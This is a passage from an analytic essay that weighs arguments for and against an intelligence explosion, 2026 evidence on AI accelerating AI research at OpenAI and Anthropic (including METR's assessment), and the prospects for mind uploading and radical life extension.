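The most important reason to expect a low k is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that a "complexity brake" slows the study of any natural system. The deeper scientists go, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware. They argued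 that to get this software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it somehow, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted for the singularity.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, apparently without reading it, and had cited only his 2001 essay. More substantially, he argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it contains fairly little information. This argument is weak, because a small genome can produce a very complicated brain, and reading the genome doesn't explain how the brain works.

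Kurzweil had a better answer to the complaint about software. He cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example shows that software doesn't always lag behind hardware, though one problem can't represent all software.

The complexity brake has mattered less to AI than Allen and Greaves expected, because engineers built large language models without a detailed theory of the brain. Still, the general worry that research gets harder as a field advances remains, and economists have measured this effect.

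*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, measures research productivity, the ratio of the rate of progress to the amount of research behind it, in several fields and in the American economy as a whole. Its best-known case is Moore's law. Thorstad reports its finding that chip makers kept the law going from 1971 to 2014 by adding labour and money while research productivity fell eighteenfold, halving about every ten years.

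Thorstad also cites drug development and agriculture. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The last fish are hard to catch because of where they are, so even a cleverer angler would struggle to catch them.

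He is right about that, but an explosion is still possible if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The chip figures show why. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, so to keep up that pace the industry needed about 18 times as much research, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count.

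If every doubling in chip performance had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated. It didn't accelerate, because chips weren't doing the research. Fully automated research would change that, although someone would still have to build the chip factories. Research effort has produced far smaller gains in drugs than in chips, so if improving AI turns out to resemble drug research, the skeptics are probably right.

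A steep enough rise in the difficulty of designing smarter minds would prevent a runaway. In an example quoted by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Naam says that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

But Naam seems to reach this figure by giving the AI much less time than the team had. A team of intelligence 1 must do four units of work to design a mind of intelligence 2. In the same time, the AI does eight units, enough to design a mind of intelligence 2.83, 41% more than its own. The next successors would reach 3.36 and 3.67, and none would ever pass 4. Naam underestimates the AI's progress, but his conclusion still holds as long as each machine has to start from scratch and gets no more time than the last.

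### Chollet on brains and bottlenecks

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, later changing "impossibility" to "implausibility". Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet thinks intelligence is situational, with the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in our tools and institutions, and that civilisation has therefore been improving itself for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

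Chollet uses IQ to argue that intelligence is not the only limit on achievement. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reproduces, he says that someone with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact on their field than someone with an IQ of 130. Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and James Watson 124, the same as many mediocre scientists. About 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or more, but Chollet doubts that many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

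This argument doesn't account for how rare IQs of 170 or above are. Roughly 600 million people have an IQ between 120 and 135, about 12,000 for every person in that higher group. Even if someone in the higher group were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, the lower group would still make 12 times as many. So we'd expect a couple of famous names from the lower group whether or not Chollet is right.

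Human IQ scores also cover a narrow range compared with what Chalmers has in mind. Yudkowsky replied directly to Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), but he treats the subject most fully in an earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Its central question is what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent.

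Part of his evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and evolution produced the difference in a few million years, apparently without each improvement taking vastly longer than the last. The practical results were enormous, since only humans build cities. This suggests that returns to better brains needn't fall quickly around the human level. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because natural selection works very differently from a research laboratory, and our ancestors weren't redesigning their own brains.

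Chollet's best argument is that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real and can speed up problem solving, but he concludes that self-improving systems in practice make linear progress or follow an S-curve.

Bottlenecks are one of Thorstad's five grounds too. If nine-tenths of a process could go faster and one-tenth couldn't, the whole process would be only ten times as fast even if the nine-tenths took no time at all. In AI research, then, instant programming wouldn't help much if the experiments still took weeks.

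The arithmetic is correct, but Thorstad goes too far when he says a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. In his own example the process becomes ten times as fast, which for AI would mean a decade of progress every year. Researchers also respond to bottlenecks by working on the slow part or finding a way to do without it. They may not always be able to, and Chollet is right that they often can't do it quickly.

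### How close are the limits?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that improvement faces physical limits. Chip makers already struggle with heat and with factories that cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Hawkins made a more general version of this objection, arguing that growth always runs into limits because exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially. He also argued that intelligence comes largely from experience, so a machine would need time to train in each field, however good its design.

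Walsh also points to mathematical limits. For some problems, no computer program can solve every case. Others become so much harder as they grow that faster computers hardly help. If each additional item doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items. As he admits, this concerns the worst cases, and approximate answers are often good enough for AI. People face the same limits and have still improved computers enormously. An AI could likewise design a better chip without finding the best possible design.

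The importance of these limits depends on how high they are, as with the ceilings that Modis proposed. Walsh says there is no reason to think that human intelligence is at or near the limit, and equally little reason to think that the limit is far above it. Ord suggests that an explosion might stop well short of perfect intelligence for more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of training data or the weaknesses of neural networks. Believers who assume that an explosion would end in something like omniscience overlook this possibility.

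### An explosion in software alone

Many of the physical objections concern chips, factories and power stations. In response, some researchers have asked whether AI could take off on a fixed stock of computers, just by improving its own software. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate the returns from such improvements.

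The model starts at the point when AI systems can do all AI research. The computers used to train such a system can then run a huge number of copies of it, so automated researchers could soon far outnumber human ones. When the copies find a way to double the software's efficiency, the same computers can run twice as many copies.

Suppose that one AI writes one research paper a month and that the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so growth slows. If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Growth speeds up only if each doubling requires less than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling also doubles the workforce.

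Eth and Davidson express this with a number r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. An explosion requires r to be above 1. In the growth model, k = 2 − 1/r, so r = 1 corresponds to k = 1. Much of their evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which compared improvements in algorithms with the number of people working on them:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Equivalent k |
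| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficient use of data) | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.75 |

The last figure is Eth and Davidson's own very rough estimate. They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields, but the estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both outcomes. They raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because measures of efficiency leave out improvements such as new abilities. Raising it is reasonable, but the size of the increase is largely guesswork.

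A bigger problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period these figures cover. Researchers had more and more machines for experiments, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the hardware. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their estimate to between about 0.5 and 2. In the growth model, this estimate, the most careful available, covers nearly the whole dispute, from k = 0 (steady progress with no acceleration) to k = 1.5 (the runaway in the table).

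Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of computing power. With better algorithms, each experiment needs less computing power, so researchers can run more experiments on the same machines. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones: OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A skeptic can answer that some ideas only work at large scale, and that researchers may already have found most of the ideas that work at their current scale. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way.

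The fizzle they describe should also worry anyone reassured by a low k. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year.

### How long does each generation take?

Even a k above 1 might not produce a singularity. In the growth model, a machine benefits from each improvement immediately, but in reality training the next system can take months. Ord calls the length of each round of improvement the generation time. He proves that growth can't reach infinity by any finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

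Suppose the k = 1.5 machine can upgrade itself only once a year, each time by the amount that the equation gives for its current intelligence. At year 20, when the continuous model reaches infinity, the machine's intelligence is about 53.

Eth and Davidson had also considered training time. They suggest that if an improvement makes training 30 times as efficient, developers could use part of the gain to finish three times sooner and the rest to train a system ten times as large. Repeating this would make each generation shorter than the last. Ord doubts that this could go on indefinitely. Some steps, such as rewriting the instructions around an existing model, take seconds but affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Others, such as developing a new method of making chips, take decades.

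He instead expects roughly four phases of progress: exponential at human speed, faster than exponential as automation shortens the generations, exponential again at machine speed, and finally flat as the systems approach a ceiling. This is a good answer to the claim that a mathematical singularity is coming, but it does little to address the fear of losing control, because the machine that upgrades itself once a year still passes 1,000 in year 24 and a million in year 27.

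Ord also warns that measuring k near 1 wouldn't settle what happens next, because returns can rise or fall later. Small differences near the borderline lead to completely different futures, and all the available measurements are rough. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times. He also points out that AI progress could cause trouble without an explosion. If automation made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would have one year to adjust to a decade's worth of progress.

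## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

One of RationalWiki's objections to the intelligence explosion is that nobody has shown that a mind can keep improving itself. Most of the evidence on either side has come from chips, drugs and chess programs. In 2026, AI companies published figures on how much their systems help build the next ones, and in November an outside group reported on one company's internal data.

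Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that "we are not there yet" and that such a system isn't inevitable. But Good's feedback loop can include people. If an AI system makes researchers faster, and they use the time saved to build a better AI system, the loop already exists, though its strength is harder to determine.

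### What the companies count

In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, measured its own performance and published the result.

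Most of OpenAI's numbers measure activity. By mid-August its research staff were running AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on a computer on their own) for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans' working time. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Neither figure measures progress, since an agent can run for hours on a bad idea. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

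OpenAI also counted experiments, and in August the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. This measure is closer to what matters, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so its researchers would probably have run more experiments anyway. The same problem affects Eth and Davidson's estimates of the returns to software research.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. "Intern" therefore seems a fair word, since interns also work on problems that somebody else chose and often need help.

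Some OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This may be better evidence than the spending. Nobody was trying to hit a target for attendance, so the number is harder to inflate.

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of code written by Claude, which is 80% by the company's own count. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking the code is now the constraint, because people still have to review what Claude writes. The 80% doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic is building better models.

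### Why automating half the work only doubles the pace

Anthropic describes its problem with code review as a case of Amdahl's law, which puts Thorstad's point about bottlenecks into a formula. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does half of the work instantly, the other half still takes half of the original time, so output only doubles. Here are some other cases:

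| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall pace if that share becomes instant | Overall pace if it becomes 12 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 7.7 |
| 100% | no limit | 12 |

Even if AI writes nearly all the code, the speedup depends on how much of the total work coding takes up. If coding took up 30% of the effort of building a model, making it instant would raise the pace by only 43%. The gain would be smaller if people had to spend more time on review.

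This is a good reason for skeptics to distrust headlines about automation, but the lower rows of the table should worry them. In the middle column, going from 90% to 95% doubles the pace again, and the last few percent add more than all the earlier automation combined. So a modest effect at 50% automation doesn't show that the effect will stay modest as automation increases.

Researchers can also work on the slow part, as they can with any of Thorstad's bottlenecks, but another step may then hold them back. OpenAI warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort, and that computing power may become a more important limit as others disappear.

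### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and a week later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's AI for the work free of charge.

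METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's method of combining many test results into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It judges, without having measured it, that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled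 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. By the formula above, a twelvefold gain would double the overall pace if it applied to about 55% of everything that goes into building a model.

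The estimates of the acceleration depend on which models they include. The lowest of Anthropic's own comes second-hand from Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by a writer who thinks rapid self-improvement would probably kill everyone. (A system card is a company's published account of a model's abilities and risks.)

| Estimated pace, compared with before | Where it comes from |
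| --- | --- |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 | METR, with Anthropic's newest unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR, with models from all developers |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR, across different ways of analysing the data |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR had data on models that Anthropic hadn't released, so the first three rows don't show progress speeding up from one month to the next. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. He may well be right, but outsiders can't test those models.

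The 1.4 figure has received too little attention. METR suggests it may be lower than 1.9 either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is probably not real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figures could also understate the acceleration if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

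Readers also have to take METR's word for a good deal, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors.

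There is some reason to do so. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So the investigators don't seem to have found what they hoped or expected to find. They also reported that research at Anthropic still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, which is not the most dramatic conclusion they could have drawn.

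Mowshowitz goes much further, writing that there are no clear bottlenecks and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR did find no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

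### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has also made a statement about acceleration in its share prospectus, which is easy to read too much into. The statement concerns a threshold in the company's safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, describes the policy's two routes to the threshold and compares three versions of the prospectus.

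A model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think it is close to having one. The threshold would also be met if the pace of progress doubled, so that one year brought as much progress as would otherwise take two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely. Doubling each researcher's productivity wouldn't be enough, because the parts of the work that don't speed up would limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

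In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in the public version of its risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the twofold threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations were inclined to think they had not.

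Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In that version, as Zinner quotes it, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model met the threshold, although it wasn't sure.

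These statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company thinks its research is going. Anthropic expects AI to double the pace, but the prospectus doesn't establish that it already has. A forecast is a sensible basis for a safety rule, since an acceleration shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished. But a forecast is much weaker evidence about what has happened so far, especially as Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report.

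Anthropic also benefits if investors expect rapid progress. At the top of its price range, the IPO would value the company at about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads self-improvement as the core of the business plan in the prospectus. But companies can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, and this prospectus invites calls for expensive safety measures. Anthropic probably believes what it wrote, but it could still be wrong.

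### What would an explosion look like?

In the growth model, an explosion requires progress to keep accelerating. METR found that scores rose at a steady rate until October 2025, then at a higher but still steady rate.

Suppose the index had been rising by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If it keeps rising by 19 points a year, AI research has become faster but isn't exploding. If the yearly gains are instead 19, 36 and 69, each about 1.9 times the last, something much more like Good's feedback loop is under way. One year of data after the bend isn't enough to tell which is happening. Like intelligence, the index has no natural scale, so people could still disagree about what even a steepening line meant.

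METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 128 in a year. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would shrink, perhaps to three months, then two, then one.

This measure is nearing its limit. Anthropic's June essay quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Beyond that point, METR's tests could miss an acceleration or a slowdown. Longer tasks would help, but they are costly to create because somebody has to find out how long a person takes to do them.

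Individual tests have a similar problem. In one test described in Anthropic's essay, an AI system has to rerun the analysis behind a published paper and reproduce its results. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Scores can't go above 100%, so they have to level off, and a plateau near the maximum doesn't show whether AI itself is still improving.

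Anthropic considers the possibility that its trends will turn into S-curves, or that shortages of energy and chips will slow them. According to The Decoder, it thinks this unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. That is weak evidence against a slowdown, since an early S-curve shows no flattening either. A second investigation like METR's in late 2027 would provide better evidence. If Anthropic were still improving its models at about twice the old rate, skeptics could fairly call the change a one-off gain from a useful tool. If the rate were four times the old one and AI caused most of the increase, they would find it very hard to explain away.

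## Can minds be uploaded and lives greatly extended?

Faster AI research won't necessarily lengthen anyone's life. Kurzweil's forecasts of mind uploading and an end to death from old age are probably his most ridiculed claims, but a skeptic could be right to reject both and still be wrong about superhuman AI.

### Does the brain's design fit in the genome?

To upload a mind, engineers would have to copy a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Kurzweil also wants to reverse-engineer the brain, which means working out its methods well enough to reproduce them in software. In a 2005 interview quoted by Econlib, he said he expected this understanding to give AI researchers new techniques.

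When critics say the brain is too complicated for this, Kurzweil points to the small size of the genome. He used this argument against Allen, and the biologist PZ Myers quotes a detailed version of it:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome.
2. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits to record, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. (Kurzweil says 800 million.)
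3. Much of the genome is repetitive, so it compresses to about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that concerns the brain. This leaves 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code.

Many commercial programs are longer than that. In an earlier version of this argument, published on Edge as *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil put the useful part of the genome at 23 million bytes and remarked that Microsoft Word was bigger.

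Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, calls the first premise "utterly false". He says the genome contains a set of molecular tools, with rules for when cells use them. The brain develops as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating that whole process. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he thinks Kurzweil's calculation would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists discovered what RHEB does by altering one protein and measuring the effect on others, and they couldn't have worked it out from the sequence. The 12-byte figure is slightly unfair to Kurzweil, because his compression comes from removing repeats. A unique sequence of that length would still need about 138 bytes, though these wouldn't explain what the protein does either.

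Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome and had meant only that the brain's design is simpler than critics assume. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, with a module of four types of neuron occurring about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a more complex module occurring about a billion times in the cortex. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that both men therefore agree that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone.

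Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answers that the information at the start of a process doesn't limit the complexity of the result. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip, for example, doesn't show how much work went into the software that runs on it. He accepts that the cortex repeats similar elements, but says that each of its pyramidal neurons is unique and that the differences matter.

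Kurzweil is right in one narrow sense. If a short recipe reliably produces brains, the general plan of a brain has a short description. But a short description can be very hard to understand or carry out. For example, a one-line formula generates the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure that nobody could have imagined from the formula alone. The recipe for a brain also works only inside living cells, which a programmer would have to simulate too.

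The argument helps even less with uploading. Identical twins have almost the same genome but different memories, so a copy of a particular person needs information that the genome doesn't contain. Kurzweil puts the number of connections in a human brain at 100 trillion. It takes about 37 bits to specify one of 86 billion neurons, so just listing where each connection leads would take some 460 terabytes, about nine million times as much as his compressed genome. He accepts a gap of roughly this size, estimating that the wiring data is a million times greater than the information in the genome. At best, his argument is about building a generic brain that would still have to learn everything.

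The science writer John Horgan makes a more general objection in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. He argues that researchers in neuroscience and genetics have mainly discovered "deeper and deeper levels of complexity", which have held back medicine. Ten years after scientists announced the first draft of the human genome, it had produced little of the promised medical benefit, and attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease had mostly failed. This is good evidence against expecting to understand the brain quickly just because data is accumulating quickly. It is weaker evidence against copying a brain, which wouldn't require knowing how the brain works, provided the copy included everything that matters.

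### From a fruit fly to a human brain

Nobody yet knows what does matter. Most researchers start with the connectome, the complete wiring diagram of a brain. To make one, they preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review how far this has got, and Yalın (2026) gives exact counts for the fruit fly:

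| Animal | Largest detailed map | Share of the brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 neurons | All of it |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 neurons, about 54.5 million synapses | All of it |
| Mouse | About 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses (1 mm³) | 0.2% |
| Human | About 16,000 cells (1 mm³) | About a millionth |

A synapse is a junction between two neurons. The mouse and human maps are also much less reliable than the fly's. People have fully checked only a small fraction of the mouse neurons and 104 of the human ones.

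Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986 and the fly's in 2024, so the number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 620,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, which means a little over 19 more doublings. At the same rate, the first human connectome would arrive in about 2107, though two data points don't establish a trend and better software could speed up the work a lot. To have one by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, researchers would need to double the number every 13 months, about four times as fast as they have so far.

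Cost and storage are obstacles too. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), although new methods can compress such images by a factor of up to 128.

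A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as the strength of each synapse and the chemicals that change how neurons respond. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for forty years, but doctoral student Davy Deng said in a talk described by the McGovern Institute that they still haven't emulated its brain activity. Recording living brains would help fill the gaps, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and in mice the figure is about 1%.

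Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Existing models of worms and flies reproduce some real behaviour, but none scores well on all the features that Zanichelli and colleagues think a faithful emulation may need.

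Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, has made the boldest claim so far. In early 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly that walks around, cleans its antennae and eats simulated banana. In *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, Wright reports Eon's claim that its virtual neurons match the firing of real ones with 95% accuracy. One of Eon's founders called the result "a copy of a biological brain".

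That description goes too far. Eon told Mindplex, in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that it couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. Its engineers instead took brain activity they knew accompanied certain movements and connected it to an existing model of a fly's body, so the link between brain and body is partly their own work. The simulated fly also can't fly. Eon hopes to simulate a whole mouse brain within two years, and according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026), the same founder expects people to start moving their minds to the cloud in five to ten years. But the largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers 0.2% of it, and current projects aim for 2–3%.

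### Would anyone survive the upload?

Even if the copying worked, the philosopher Susan Schneider says in Nautilus' *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?*, the upload wouldn't be conscious and wouldn't be you, so uploading would be suicide. The neuroscientist Anil Seth compares believing that simulations can be conscious to thinking that a computer must get wet inside when it simulates a rainstorm. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, however, argues that the pattern of a person's neural circuits is the self, and that our grandchildren will be amazed that we chose to die rather than preserve it.

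Even if uploads are conscious, the original people may not have survived. If a scanner could copy a brain without harming it, the original person would still be there afterward, and destroying the original would look like killing someone rather than moving them. Present methods need a dead brain, so the question doesn't come up, but it remains unanswered. The New Atlantis describes how the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to avoid the problem in 1988 by imagining a surgeon who replaces the brain a few neurons at a time. Scientists can't yet replace even one real neuron with an artificial one, according to a neuroscientist quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*.

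One of the astrophysicist Adam Becker's objections to uploading in his book *More Everything Forever* is moral. Carrigan quotes the passage in *The millions of instances of (accidental) torture*. A slight mismatch between signals from the eyes and ears can cause nausea or pain, so engineers who perfected uploading by trial and error could create thousands or millions of sentient beings in that state or worse. This is a strong reason not to experiment carelessly on simulated human brains, but it doesn't show that uploading is impossible. The objection also assumes that uploads can be conscious, which Schneider denies.

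Becker sees no good reason to expect the future Kurzweil describes. But he told Riley, in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, that he doesn't consider the quest to build AI foolish or doomed. He is right to separate the two, because emulating a brain is only one possible route to superhuman AI, and today's language models came from another. The slow progress of brain mapping doesn't refute Chalmers's emulation argument, since he allowed centuries for the work.

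Uploading may depend on progress in AI, rather than the reverse. AI has already made connectomes much cheaper by tracing neurons automatically, and a superhuman AI might do far more. Anyone certain that uploading is centuries away is therefore assuming that no such AI will arrive soon, or that it wouldn't help much.

### Adding more than a year every year

The usual forecast about ageing is that medicine will soon add more than one year to life expectancy each year. Believers call this "longevity escape velocity", because people who lived long enough to benefit would have their expected death move further away each year. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey set out an early version of the idea in a 2004 essay, *Escape Velocity*.

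For most of adult life, the risk of dying within a year rises by roughly 10% with each year of age. Without medical progress, someone with a 1.5% risk this year will have a 1.65% risk next year. If medicine cuts the death rate at every age by 10% in the meantime, the risk will be 1.485%, slightly lower than before. So death rates have to fall by about 10% every year for a person's risk to stop rising with age. Life expectancy then grows by about a year per year. If death rates fall by only 2.5% a year, it grows by about three months a year.

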